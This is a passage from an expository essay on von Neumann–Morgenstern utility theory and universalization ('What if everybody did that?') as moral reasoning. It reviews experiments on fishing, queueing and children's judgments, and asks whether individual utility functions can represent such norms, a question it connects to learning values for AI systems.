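# Human values that are not individual preferences: universalizing norms, group rationality and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

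## Preferences, utility functions and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A universalizing norm forbids an act because of what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, even if one person doing it would hurt nobody. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, the psychologists Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) give the example of picking flowers in a public park to take home. Taking a single bunch would barely change the park, but a visitor who leaves the flowers alone may still explain her choice by asking, "What if everybody did that?"

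Her refusal fits awkwardly with the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person weighs what her own act will bring about. It raises the question of whether the refusal is a preference at all, in the sense that economists represent with an individual utility function. It also raises the question of whose rationality the refusal expresses, since she gains nothing by refusing alone, but the visitors as a group keep their park if they all reason as she does. People often confuse three claims about such cases: that no utility function can represent the norm, that a utility function can represent it only with a richer description of the act's results, and that the individual is the wrong unit of choice. The dispute matters in artificial intelligence because developers train some systems on human choices and comparisons and treat these as evidence of what people value.

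### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

In decision theory, an agent is anyone who can deliberate and act, usually a single person. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, which she may state or show through her choices. An outcome is what results from a choice. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a known probability, and a sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

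Such a function is easy to construct when there are finitely many options and no chance is involved. If the agent can compare every pair of options and her ranking never runs in a circle, we can order the options from worst to best and number them. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same ranking as 1, 2, 300. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal.

Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, are not enough once an agent has to choose under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she gets wet if it rains and walks dry and unburdened if it doesn't. Suppose getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella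 5, and walking dry and unburdened 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

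A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how far apart they are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in a 1944 book, found a way to measure these distances using lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Someone offers you a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjusts the chance of Cardiff until you don't mind which you get. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

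The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit. Because the scale is arbitrary, two people may have the same utilities for the three cities even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad. Without further assumptions, the sum of their utilities therefore does not measure the good of the pair.

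### The four axioms and what the theorem proves

The measurement works only if a person's preferences meet certain conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified these conditions, which decision theorists now usually state as four axioms. In these axioms, A, B and C stand for any outcomes or lotteries.

- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A, or both (in which case she is indifferent). A diner who looks at soup and salad wants one of them more, or does not mind which she gets.
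- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. A commuter who likes the train better than the bus, and the bus better than driving, likes the train better than driving.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain.
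- Independence: if she ranks A at least as high as B, then she ranks a lottery that yields A with probability p, and otherwise C, at least as high as the same lottery with B in the place of A, whatever C and p may be. Someone who would rather have an apple than a pear would rather have a raffle ticket for an apple than an equally lucky ticket for a pear.

In his textbook chapter *Preference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds a fifth condition that other presentations leave implicit. Under this condition, the agent cares only about the final probabilities of the prizes, and so treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries the same as a single lottery with the same overall chances.

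Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

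The proof starts with preferences that satisfy the axioms and constructs a numerical utility function to represent them. It does not show that the agent maximizes a quantity of satisfaction in her head, or that any actual person meets the axioms. Schwarz notes that numbers in scientific models generally stand for facts that are not themselves numerical. A pencil's length, for example, is the same whether it is given as 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches. Several philosophers go further and object that an agent who can be represented as having a utility function does not necessarily have one, because she can also be represented as someone who does not maximize utility. So even if a utility function fit the park visitor's choices perfectly, we still would not know whether she was moved by a wish to maximize anything.

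### Independence and the coin toss

Independence is the axiom that makes utility linear in probability, so half the chance of a prize contributes exactly half as much. In the holiday example, you are indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise). If a ticket gives you a 1/2 chance of Bangkok and a 1/2 chance of Amsterdam, then by independence you can replace Bangkok with that gamble without making the ticket better or worse. The ticket now gives you Cardiff with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and Amsterdam with probability 5/8. Its utility is therefore 3/8, which matches the formula's 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0.

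The same swap works for every prize in every lottery. Replacing each prize with the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good reduces the lottery to some chance of the best outcome and some chance of the worst. The chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where it is higher. If the agent rejects independence, the first swap is not justified, because she may value Bangkok differently when it is one of two possible prizes than when it is certain.

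Independence implies that a lottery between two options can never be better than both of them. Suppose you rank B at least as high as A, and consider two coin tosses. The first gives B on heads and B on tails, so it is simply B. The second gives A on heads and B on tails. The tosses differ only on heads, so independence requires you to rank B at least as high as the second toss. If you are indifferent between A and B but strictly prefer a coin toss between them, you violate the axiom.

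People do have such preferences. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the book that contains his chapter, Schwarz retells a case from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. If "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" each have a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1 as well. No other utilities would rank the toss above both outcomes, because an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. Schwarz thinks it is absurd to call her irrational for valuing fairness.

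An older problem from the French economist Maurice Allais causes trouble without involving fairness. A ball is drawn from an urn containing 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Many people prefer £1000 for certain to a gamble that pays £1000 on red, £1200 on green and nothing on blue. When red pays nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer £1200 on green alone to £1000 on green or blue. Within each pair, the options differ only in what they pay on green and blue. For a utility function u, the first choice implies that 0.20 × u(£1000) is greater than 0.19 × u(£1200) + 0.01 × u(£0), and the second implies that it is smaller.

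Cases like these have made independence the most disputed of the four axioms. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians found they could drop without contradiction, and rejects the usual defence that anyone who violates independence can be exploited. The comparison seems fair mathematically, since several worked-out theories of choice do without the axiom, but their existence does not settle whether a rational person may violate it.

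### Revealed preference

Economists have long been wary of utilities that nobody can observe. The ordinalists of the early twentieth century, including Vilfredo Pareto, held that choices were the only secure evidence of utility. If you take tea when you could have had coffee, tea has more utility for you, and little more can be said about its utility. The theory of revealed preference identifies preference with choice, or with the disposition to choose. This makes completeness almost automatic, because a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them.

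Most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference differently, as a judgement about which option is better that explains the choice. On that understanding, completeness is a substantive requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks whether a person must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone with no view would still pick one if she had to, and an observer would then attribute to her a preference she does not have.

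An observer in the park sees only that a visitor walks past the flowers without picking them. She might be following a norm against picking them, have hay fever, or fear a fine. The observer cannot tell which from this one choice, but might be able to from her choices in other circumstances. For example, a visitor who fears a fine may pick the flowers once the warden has gone home.

### The prisoner's dilemma

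The question of whose rationality the norm expresses comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested on two colleagues in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, who can each stay silent ("cooperate") or confess ("defect"). The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

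| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. Expected utility gives the same answer. If the other player cooperates with probability q, regardless of what you do, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q more. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated. Tossing a coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates would not improve on 3, since each would then expect only 2.5.

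According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a common view is that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. The dilemma can arise even if the players are unselfish, because payoffs expressed as utilities already include whatever each player cares about, including the other's welfare. Suppose instead that the payoffs are in dollars and each player cares only about the total the two of them receive. Cooperating then yields a total of 6 or 5, depending on the other's move, and defecting yields 5 or 2. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so players with these concerns are in a different game, one without the dilemma. Players who pursue their own unselfish goals can still face a dilemma if those goals conflict in the right way.

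Social dilemmas extend the problem to any number of people. Each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. A lone defector in the two-person game lowers the other player's payoff by 3 points, whereas a lone flower-picker in the park does no harm that other visitors would notice. Concern for others' welfare is enough to make a player cooperate in the dollar version above, but it gives a park visitor much less reason not to pick the flowers.

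### What may count as an outcome

The theorem does not limit what an outcome may be. The prizes in a lottery can be a banana, a million dollars or a death, and an agent can prefer giving her money to charity over spending it on dinners. Outcomes can also include facts about how a result came about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out, if an act involves lying, one can include the lie in the description of every outcome the act might have.

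Suppose the park visitor won't pick the park's flowers but would gladly accept a bunch of the same flowers from a friend's garden. If an outcome records only whether she has flowers on her table and whether the park still looks nice, no single utility function over those outcomes fits both choices, because she ranks flowers above no flowers in one case and below in the other. If the outcome also records whether she took the flowers from a place where not everyone could do the same, the two bunches are different outcomes and the contradiction disappears without any change to the axioms or her choices.

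## The question "What if everyone did that?" and how people use it

The park visitor is universalizing when she asks "What if everybody did that?" and leaves the flowers alone. Levine and colleagues make her question precise by comparing an imagined world where nobody does the act, because everyone feels bound not to, with one where everyone who would like to do it does.

Let U(n) be how well things go for everyone together when n people do the act, and let nᵢ be the number of people who would do it if they felt free to. Universalization forbids the act, even to a single person, when

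U(nᵢ) < U(0).

Suppose a lake can support up to seven people fishing with a powerful new hook, but loses its fish if more use it. If only three people want to use the hook, the fish would survive all three using it, so the test permits it. If ten people want to use it, the test forbids all ten from doing so, even if only one of them actually would.

Levine and colleagues call this a threshold problem. A few people can do the act without hurting anyone, but everyone suffers once the number passes a limit. Other social dilemmas have no such threshold. Each piece of litter makes a street slightly worse, so U(n) falls steadily. When drivers choose a side of the road, U(n) is highest if they all choose the same one. A single litterer or a single driver on the wrong side already makes other people worse off, so we can condemn them without imagining that everyone did the same. The sole user of the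 hook makes nobody worse off, so ordinary concern about harm gives us no reason to object, but universalization does.

### Harm, rules and imitation

Someone who counts only the harm of her own act compares the lake as it is with how it would be if one more person used the hook. If nobody else uses it, she gets more fish and the others get no fewer, so she has no reason not to use it.

Uncertainty can give her a reason to refuse the hook that doesn't depend on universalizing. If she doesn't know how many others have the hook, hers might be the one that wipes out the lake's fish. Suppose the fish are worth $50,000 to the town and the chance that her hook makes the difference is 1 in 100. The expected loss is then $500, which may well exceed what the extra fish are worth to her. The two ways of thinking clearly give different answers only when she knows that too few others will use the hook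 for hers to matter.

Universalization also differs from obeying a rule, because it can condemn an act that no rule yet covers, such as using a newly marketed hook. Many people obey rules for their own sake. *Why people follow rules* reports online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the baseline versions, 55–70% followed an arbitrary rule even though doing so left them worse off, they acted anonymously and alone, and breaking it hurt no one. Since each participant acted separately, presumably no one would have been hurt if everyone had broken the rule, so universalization is a poor explanation of why they obeyed.

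In everyday life, universalizing is hard to separate from obeying the law. Levine points out in MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* that universalization could solve many collective problems that governments have already solved by regulation. A passenger who pays her bus fare may be thinking about what would happen if nobody paid, or she may be obeying the law.

A person who copies others looks at what they do, or at what they consider wrong. If her neighbours keep using their old hooks, so does she, and if they all switch to the new one, she does too. A universalizer's answer depends on how many people want to use the new hook and how many users the lake can support, so it doesn't change when her neighbours start using the hook.

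### The philosophical forms

The best-known ancestor of the test is Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant tells us to act only on a maxim that we could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including her purpose. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so a false promise would no longer get anyone a loan. On a common reading, the maxim fails because the act would defeat its own purpose if everyone did it. Picking the park's flowers fails in the same way, since there would soon be none left to pick.

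Rule consequentialism, which Richard Brandt and others developed in the twentieth century, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best overall consequences. Derek Parfit thought that the best version of Kant's view leads to the same conclusion. According to Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), Parfit held that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. T. M. Scanlon instead asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, so one person's serious complaint can defeat a rule that would benefit many others a little. Scanlon's theory is a form of contractualism, which treats morality as a matter of what people could agree to. Le Pargneux also classes universalization as contractualist, because asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act a certain way resembles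 working out what everyone could accept.

The generalization argument, which Marcus Singer set out in a 1955 article, stays closest to the everyday question: if it would be bad for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it without a special justification. This leaves open why a person should care what would happen if everyone did it, when not everyone will. *Cooperation*, a philosophical article about whether to use less energy, gives a Kantian answer. People who don't cooperate let others fix the problem for them and so make an unfair exception of themselves. This Kantian argument applies to people who want the collective effort to succeed, for example because they want a sustainable planet, even if their own contribution makes no difference.

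### Dentists and people named John

Taken literally, the question "What if everyone did that?" would rule out too much. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food. Singer dealt with such cases by saying the argument doesn't apply when it would be bad if everyone did something and also bad if nobody did. A world without dentists would be bad too, so the argument doesn't apply to becoming one.

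Levine and colleagues change the question instead. They ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to become a dentist, which is roughly how things already are, and few people want to. In an earlier abstract, *What if everybody did that?*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked what would happen if everyone in a similar situation acted the same way. Under that wording, becoming a dentist passes the test only if we decide that people with no interest in dentistry are not in a similar situation. The later wording makes that decision part of the test by counting only people who would want to act.

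This means that what one person may do depends on what other people like. John may use the powerful hook if his neighbours prefer a quiet afternoon with few fish, but not if they are as keen to catch fish as he is. Psychologists can test this prediction. Some readers will find it odd, because John's act and its results are the same in both cases.

Narrow descriptions create the opposite problem by permitting too much. If John uses the hook on July 17, he may be following a principle that lets anyone use it, but his act fits equally well with a principle that covers only people called John, or only that day. If a description is detailed enough to fit only one person, any act that is harmless when one person does it will pass the test. Levine and colleagues raise this problem but leave it open.

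Philosophers have restricted the permitted descriptions in several ways. Kant considers the maxim on which John really acts. John wants the hook so that he can catch more fish, and his name is irrelevant. Singer held that nobody can claim an exemption on grounds that everyone else could match. If John may cite his name, Mary may cite hers, and soon everyone is exempt. Rule consequentialists consider what would happen if a whole community learned and accepted a rule, and this test favours simple, general rules.

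Economists who model universalization must also decide which acts count as equivalent. Salonia describes people who value an act by what would happen if everyone else acted equivalently. In his model, the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom holds only among acts that people universalize in the same way, so this decision affects where the axiom holds.

### Lyons's collapse argument

The philosopher David Lyons raised a harder problem in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), one that arises even when the descriptions of acts contain no names or dates. He criticized the utilitarian version of the generalization argument, which judges an act by the total consequences of everyone doing acts of the same kind. He argued that this test, properly applied, always gives the same verdict as judging each act by its own consequences.

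The argument begins with the premise that a description of an act must include everything that affects its consequences. If we leave something out, we will group together acts that have different results, and our verdict on the group will be wrong for some of them. What other people are doing affects the consequences, especially near a threshold, so a full description of John's act is "using the new hook at a lake where nobody else uses it".

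If everyone did *that*, no lake in the country would lose its fish, because each lake can have only one sole user of the hook at a time. The generalization test permits John's act, and so does a simple count of the harm he does.

The two tests also give the same verdict elsewhere along the curve. At the lake that can bear seven hooks, someone who uses the hook when exactly seven others already do destroys the fish. Everyone who did the same elsewhere would destroy the fish there, so the act fails both tests. Someone who uses the hook after the fish have gone does no further harm, and neither would anyone else in that position, so the act passes both. Once an act is completely described, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same verdict as asking about the single act.

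The main question is whether the description of an act should include how other people behave. Lyons had a good reason to include it, because if only consequences matter, it is hard to justify ignoring something that affects them. A defender of universalization needs a further reason to leave it out.

One such reason is that moral rules must work for a community. Rule consequentialists such as Brandt ask what would happen if people generally accepted a rule, including the effort of teaching it and the mistakes people would make in applying it. "Use the hook only where nobody else will" is a risky rule to teach twenty keen fishermen, because several may believe at the same time that they are alone. Lyons himself did not claim that such theories collapse.

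The other reason is fairness. John's use of the hook is harmless only because nineteen other people who would like to use it hold back. Their restraint can hardly excuse him if he is no more entitled to an exemption than they are. The "felt free" version of the test reflects this by keeping people's wishes as they are and removing their restraint, so it forbids John to use the hook when nineteen others want to.

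An act consequentialist will reply that this makes John give up fish for nobody's benefit. J. J. C. Smart called this sort of obedience "rule worship". I don't think the collapse argument settles that dispute, but it shows that a universalizer who resists the collapse must care about something besides the actual consequences of single acts.

### The fishing studies

Levine and colleagues designed their 2020 experiments to test whether ordinary people count the restraint of others in John's favour. They first asked 150 people, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, to read twelve short stories about wrongdoing and say which explanations of the wrong were convincing. For threshold problems, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" 77% of the time, compared with 32% for unfairness and 20% for harm. They also accepted it 52% of the time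 for stories in which someone simply hurt another person, so people find the phrase fairly convincing even where it isn't needed.

The main experiment avoided asking for explanations. In the story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake without depleting it. Then a new hook that catches many more fish becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants the hook and asks each of the others about it.

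In the low-interest version, none of the other nineteen wants the hook, because they have enough fish and enjoy a leisurely pace. In the high-interest version, all nineteen would like to catch more fish, but each has decided against the hook for fear of harming the lake. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, and no rule forbids it. Participants said whether it would be morally acceptable for him to use it.

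In the low-interest version, 76% said yes, compared with 44% in the high-interest version. The comparison included about 600 people, and stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results. On Lyons's full description, John does the same thing in both versions, because he uses a hook that nobody else will use. Some participants evidently judged him by what the others wanted to do.

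The researchers compared universalization with four other accounts of how people might judge John.

| Account | What decides the judgment | If many others want the hook | If the lake has no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization | The lake with every interested person using the hook, against the lake with nobody using it | Less acceptable once their number passes the threshold | Acceptable |
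| Outcome | The lake with one more hook, against the lake as it is | No change | No change |
| Pessimistic outcome | The same, on the assumption that everyone interested will go ahead | Less acceptable only near the threshold, where one more hook matters | Acceptable |
| Rule | Whether a rule forbids the hook | No change | No change |
| Norm | How many other people think it wrong | Less acceptable, if their restraint looks like disapproval | No change |

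The first experiment counts against the outcome and rule accounts, because in both versions John had the same effect on the lake and there was no rule. It also counts against the pessimistic account, according to which nineteen other hooks would have destroyed the lake before John's could matter. It doesn't rule out the norm account, since nineteen people who want the hook but refuse it may give the impression that using it is wrong.

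A second experiment therefore kept the others' attitudes fixed and changed the lake. All twenty vacationers would be interested in the hook, but the others had a personal commitment to traditional fishing and didn't know that the lake had a threshold. John's use of the hook was acceptable to 51% of participants when more than five hooks would destroy the fish, and to 93% when the lake had no threshold. A norm against the hook can't explain this difference, because the others refused it equally firmly in both versions.

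Fairness remains a plausible explanation of both results. John profits from other people's restraint in the lake with a threshold, but not in the lake without one. A separate group that read the high-interest story accepted universalization as an explanation of the wrong in 86% of cases and unfairness in 56%. On the Kantian view in *Cooperation*, the two explanations are compatible, because asking "What if everyone did that?" reveals the unfair exception. A psychologist studying how people reach these judgments would still need to tell the two apart.

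### Whose welfare counts

A third experiment tested whether people care how universal use would affect John himself, as the Kantian idea of a self-defeating act suggests. In the new story, John runs a motorized tour boat and wants to use a better engine oil. If all the fishermen used the oil too, the fish would die, but John's tours would go on as before, so universal use would no longer defeat the purpose of his act.

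Participants still found it less acceptable when many others wanted the oil, with 42% approving in the high-interest version and 71% in the low-interest one. Another group's answers confirmed that the story worked as intended. In that group, 88% thought John would be no worse off if everyone used the oil, but only 14% thought the same of the fishermen. So the participants who universalized were considering everyone who used the lake. This is closer to rule consequentialism or contractualism than to the self-defeat reading of Kant, though the results can't show whether people add up welfare or imagine what everyone would agree to.

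### The model and its fit

Levine and colleagues turned the comparison of imagined worlds into a formula for the probability that someone judges the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

Here τ measures how strongly the difference between the two worlds affects the judgment, and β measures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. For example, suppose τ = 2 and β = −1 (my own illustrative values), and U(0) = 0. If everyone who wants the hook can use it without harm or gain, U(nᵢ) is also 0 and the probability of approval is 73%. If their using it would ruin the lake, so that U(nᵢ) is −1, the probability falls to 27%. The outcome account uses the same formula, but replaces U(0) and U(nᵢ) with the utilities of the lake as it is and the lake with one more hook.

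To test the model in more detail, the researchers showed each participant six versions of the fishing story, in which 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people wanted the hook. Half of the participants read about a lake that could bear four hooks and would collapse at seven, and the other half about one that could bear ten and would collapse at thirteen. Approval fell most sharply where the number of interested people passed the lake's threshold. A statistical model that included the threshold predicted the answers better than one that used only the number of interested people. Universalization predicts this result, but the norm account doesn't.

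Most participants did not follow this pattern. Fifty-five percent judged John's act acceptable in all six versions, and 18% judged it acceptable in none. The remaining 27% changed their answers between versions, and as a group they did so where the universalization model predicts. The 18% may have been objecting to the harm they expected from John's act alone. When the researchers asked another group how the fishermen would fare, about 15% thought that even a single hook would make things worse.

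The researchers also used that second group's ratings to improve the model. They replaced the assumption that welfare stays flat up to the threshold and then drops with the average ratings, which sloped down a little on both sides of the threshold. This improved the fit, lowering the Akaike information criterion (on which lower is better) from 621 to 609. The model used the same values of τ and β for both lakes, so the difference between the two groups' judgments came entirely from the position of the threshold.

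The researchers fitted the model only to the 27% of participants whose answers varied, or roughly 95 people, so its good fit shows only that universalization describes those people well. The earlier experiments give somewhat higher estimates of how common universalizing was in the whole sample. Subtracting 44% from 76% suggests that 32% of participants universalized. For the second experiment, the paper gives about 35%, although its published approval rates differ by 42 points. The 27% may also be too low because people who read six nearly identical stories in a row may prefer to stay consistent.

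The samples were also selective. The researchers excluded 39% of the recruits in the main experiment, 42% in the second and half of those who read the six stories, because they failed control questions. This was reasonable, since a participant who doesn't believe that the other fishermen will hold back may fear that John's hook will be one of many. But the results then describe people who accepted a story with unusual certainty about what others will do, and most of us seldom have that certainty about all our neighbours.

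### Children

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed reasoning from universal principles at the sixth and highest stage of moral development, which he thought people rarely reached without philosophical training. He classified people by the justifications they gave, but Levine and colleagues suspected that children might universalize before they could explain it. They tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 on the Boston Common, a public park.

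In one of the stories, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that children walk home on. In the low-interest version, he is the only one who wants a rock. In the high-interest version, all the children collect rocks but have decided to leave these in place to keep the path intact. Jimmy is alone when he takes the rock, and nobody else is going to take one.

Children were more likely to say "okay" when the first story they heard was the low-interest version. The effect was modest (0.19 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for adults in the main fishing experiment) and did not change detectably with age. The answers of 201 adults who heard the same stories also differed between the two versions. The paper reports the direction of this adult result backwards, evidently by mistake, since it also reports that the result repeats the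 one from the fishing story.

The evidence for individual children is weaker. Of the 180 who judged both stories, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 (14%) approved only when Jimmy alone wanted a rock, and 11 approved only when everyone did. MIT News reported that most of the children thought it wrong to take a rock if everyone wanted one and permissible if only one child did. That could be true only of the separate groups who heard each version first, because only those 26 of the children who heard both answered that way.

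According to MIT News, the children couldn't explain their judgments. This fits the suspicion that the ability to universalize comes before the philosophy, but it is harder to reconcile with *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022), which says universalization is probably slow, deliberate thinking because it takes so much information and effort. Perhaps the children needed less effort because the stories told them who wanted a rock, and it is easy to see what happens to a path made of rocks when everyone takes one.

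### When people may leave the queue

The fishing stories have a similar limitation for adults, since participants learned exactly how many hooks the lake could bear. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people universalize when they have to work out the consequences themselves. They also asked when people think it is acceptable to break an established rule, the one against cutting in line. They used a video game that Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine had introduced in *Flexibility in moral cognition*.

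In the game, eight characters collect water and carry it to buckets on the other side of a map. They start in a queue, and no two can stand on the same square. One character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. On some maps everyone could do this without trouble because the water is easy to reach from many sides. On others there is a single well or a narrow path, and the characters would block one another. Forty-nine people watched clips from 39 maps and rated how acceptable the character's behaviour was. Another 50 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the characters felt free to leave the queue.

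To predict these ratings, the researchers simulated what would happen on each map if everybody left the line. Each simulated character took the shortest path to the water, treated the others as obstacles and planned again after every step. The researchers compared the total time needed with the time needed if all had stayed in line. The results correlated closely with the second group's ratings (r = 0.84), so people could roughly foresee what would happen without being told.

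Unlike the sole user of the hook, a queue-jumper often delays other people. The researchers therefore calculated several effects of the one character leaving: the change in everyone's total time, the number of places others lost in the finishing order, the time others lost, and the gap between the first and last to finish. They combined these with the simulated result of everyone leaving to predict each map's average moral rating. The combined model accounted for about 79% of the variation between maps, compared with about 70% without universalization.

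In one map, a character sneaks into a narrow path after two others have entered it. This improves the total time and the equality between the characters, and harms the others very little, but participants judged it wrong. If everyone had rushed for the path, all would have been worse off.

Kwon and colleagues write that all five predictors were significant, but the time that others lost is not significant in their table. A version of the model that judged the imagined rush by the time people would lose fitted almost as well as the version that used everyone's total time. The study therefore supports the claim that people consider what would happen if everyone left the queue, but it does not show how they evaluate that outcome.

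In the queue study, universalization significantly predicted the ratings of 64% of individual participants. This figure measures something different from the 27% in the fishing study. A participant in the queue study counted as universalizing if the simulated rush helped to predict her ratings once the other effects were taken into account, even if she also weighed harm and welfare. No participant judged leaving the queue wrong on every map, so none treated the rule as absolute.

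What people see also seems to affect how they imagine a world where everyone acts the same way. Even when the map stayed the same, participants' ratings of how things would go if everyone left the queue changed with the success of the one character who left it. Kwon and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on what they had just watched. If so, some of what looks like reasoning about what would happen if everyone did something may be a reaction to seeing one person do it.

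Awad and colleagues studied queues using written stories set at a deli, an airport and a single-occupancy bathroom. Le Pargneux reports that they asked participants about various consequences of cutting in line, and that moral judgments correlated most strongly with answers about what would happen if this kind of line-cutting were always allowed. The influence could run in either direction, since a person who already disapproves of an act may expect worse results if it became common. Levine co-authored all three queue studies, so they extend her theory to a new setting but do not test it independently.

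### Other countries

Nearly all the participants in the 2023 queue study had grown up in the United States. *How universal is universalization?*, a preprint, reports a test with 2,652 participants in 20 countries, using a video game that needs no particular language. The researchers found that universalization played an important part in judgments about breaking rules in every country, though its strength varied. This is the broadest evidence so far that the reasoning is not limited to Americans. However, the study tested exceptions to a rule, so it provides less evidence about cases such as the new hook, where people have to decide whether there should be a rule at all. In July 2025, Le Pargneux still listed cultural variation in this kind of reasoning among the open questions.

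### From judgments to costly choices

In the fishing and queue studies, participants judged someone else. They gave up no fish and lost no time by disapproving, and a person who condemns John might still use the hook herself. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people think is permissible for others than of how they behave when restraint means giving something up.

The experiments in *Why people follow rules* made restraint costly, but their rule was arbitrary and protected nobody. Many people will pay to obey even such a rule, so when someone refrains from a profitable act, it is harder to attribute this to universalization. Economists have also looked for universalization in games where people may have several motives. According to *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a theoretical paper on bargaining, van Leeuwen and Alger explained people's choices better by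 combining universalization with concern for others' payoffs than by using either alone. This is more direct evidence about behaviour, although a formula can predict a person's choices without describing how she made them.

Outside the laboratory, people often don't universalize when they could. MIT News gives climate change as an example and reports Levine's suggestion that people may not know enough about the harm that would result if everyone acted as they do. Reluctance to make sacrifices seems to me at least as likely an explanation. It is easy to disapprove of John's hook, but someone who universalizes about her own flights may have to give them up.

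## Whether a utility function can express the norm

If the number of people who want to do something can make it wrong for one person to do it, her preferences may not fit the standard theory. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI systems and institutions should represent values, makes the stronger claim that norm-driven choice in some cases "cannot be represented as individual preference optimization at all". It cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson for this and offers no proof of its own. It also concedes, in the same passage, that economists can technically model norms with preferences about other people or with utility functions tied to social roles. Both statements can be true, because whether a utility function can represent a norm depends on how much the description of an outcome includes.

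### One hook and two lakes

Ruth and twenty other people fish at a lake, and each catches 10 fish a week. A new hook would raise her catch to 15. The lake can sustain five people using the hook, but would run out of fish if many more did. This example adapts the story from Levine and colleagues so that Ruth makes the choice herself.

None of the other twenty wants the hook at the quiet lake, while all twenty want it at the keen lake but have decided not to use it. Ruth knows for certain that nobody else will use the hook at either lake, whatever she does. She also knows that nobody will ever find out what she chooses, so she can't set a bad example or make anyone envious.

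Ruth asks what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook. The quiet lake would then have one user and the keen lake twenty-one, so she uses the hook at the quiet lake and refuses it at the keen one. The argument that no utility function can represent her choices has three premises:

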